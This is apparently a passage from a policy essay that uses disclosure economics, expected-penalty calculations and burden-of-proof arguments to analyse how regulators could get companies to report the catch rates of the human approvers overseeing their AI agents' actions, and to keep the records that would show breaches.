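In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies might voluntarily reveal even unfavourable information. Suppose many companies have employees who approve AI actions, and the share of bad actions these employees stop, called the catch rate, is spread evenly across companies from 0% to 100%. Each company can prove its rate or stay silent, but it can't lie.

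If every company stays silent, the regulator can only assume that each has the average rate, 50%. Companies with higher rates then gain by publishing them. The average among those still silent falls to 25%, so companies above 25% publish too. This continues until only the companies with the lowest rates have no reason to publish, and the regulator can assume that a silent company has the lowest possible rate.

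The argument fails if the regulator doesn't know what a company knows. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. Suppose only a share p of the companies have measured their catch rate, and the others have nothing to publish. A company that knows its rate will stay silent if the rate is below some threshold t. At that threshold, publishing and staying silent leave the same impression, so t must equal the average rate of all silent companies:

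t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

If half of the companies have measured their catch rate, the threshold t is about 41%. Companies that know their rate is below that can hide among those that haven't measured theirs. About 71% of the silent companies have nothing to publish, so a regulator who accused all of them of concealment would be wrong about most of them. If a law required companies to measure their catch rates and 95% did so, the threshold would fall to about 18%.

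The Medicare case had the same difficulty. Australian officials had no reason to expect a message from OpenAI, so they couldn't distinguish its silence in July, when it apparently didn't know about the breach, from its silence in late August, when it did. A duty to keep and review logs would help, because the regulator would then know what the company should be able to report.

### When breaking the rule pays

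Companies may also lie, or break the rule and hope that nobody notices. A simple way to estimate whether a fine deters them is to multiply it by the chance of detection. For the hypothetical company that faces a maximum fine of €600 million, a 20% chance of detection gives

0.20 × €600 million = €120 million

If unapproved actions would earn the company €150 million, it would still gain an average of €30 million after penalties. To remove that profit, the regulator would need a detection rate above 25% or a fine above €750 million. Since the law limits the fine, better detection is usually the only option. The regulator must also be able to prove the breaches it detects. If half of them end without a fine because the records are inadequate, the expected penalty falls to €60 million.

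The calculation leaves out lost customers, lawsuits and the personal risk to executives, all of which can deter a company more than the fine does. But managers may underestimate the chance of detection.

Penalties under the Illinois act are much smaller, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty for a first hidden violation is at most $200,000, less than the estimated cost of the cheapest AAL-1 audit. Refusing to hire an auditor is riskier because the missing report would be obvious.

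A reduced fine for companies that report their own breaches could help in cases like OpenAI's, where a company discovers a breach after the event. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses how large the reduction can be. If the expected penalty for silence is €120 million, a company would save money by reporting for a certain fine of €110 million. But if the reduced fine were €60 million, a company could plan a breach worth €100 million, report it and keep €40 million. The expected penalty of €120 million would otherwise have deterred that breach. The reduced fine should therefore be only slightly below the expected penalty for silence.

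### Who has to prove compliance

A legislature could also require the developer to prove that it complied, as the Amsterdam court in effect required of Uber. If the law lists the records that every company must keep, the regulator knows which records a silent company should have been able to produce, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies again. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with disputes going to arbitration.

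The penalty for a missing record has to be at least as high as the penalty for the breach it would prove. If a log would prove a breach that carries a €600 million fine, and the fine for losing the log is €200 million, a dishonest company will get rid of the log. But such a high penalty would be harsh on a firm that lost its log by accident while moving its storage. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring companies to keep a copy with an outside party, so that the record survives if the company loses its own.

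This burden of proof is easier to justify as a condition for operating than as a basis for punishment. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas prosecutors normally have to prove a crime. A regulator could therefore suspend an assistant's permission to send email when the records are inadequate, but impose the largest fines only when it can prove a breach.

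The main objection is that requiring proof of compliance favours large firms. A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million and 10% for one that makes $10 million. Large developers also have lawyers and security teams who can produce the records, and they may welcome a rule that keeps smaller competitors out. Illinois avoids much of this by auditing only companies above its revenue threshold. But an unapproved payment does the same damage when the agent comes from a smaller company that isn't audited.

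For a tool-only or approval-gated rule, the burden could instead depend on what a system can do. A small firm whose assistant only searches letters could submit a list of the assistant's functions, the mail administrator's record of the account's permissions, and the network settings. A firm whose agent makes payments would need continuous records and planted tests. Small firms could also buy a standard approval gate. If its maker paid $1 million for an audit and had 1,000 customers, the audit would cost $1,000 per customer, though each customer would still have to prove its own settings were correct. Large providers may be best placed to sell such gates, so this would lower costs for small firms but could make them more dependent on their biggest suppliers.
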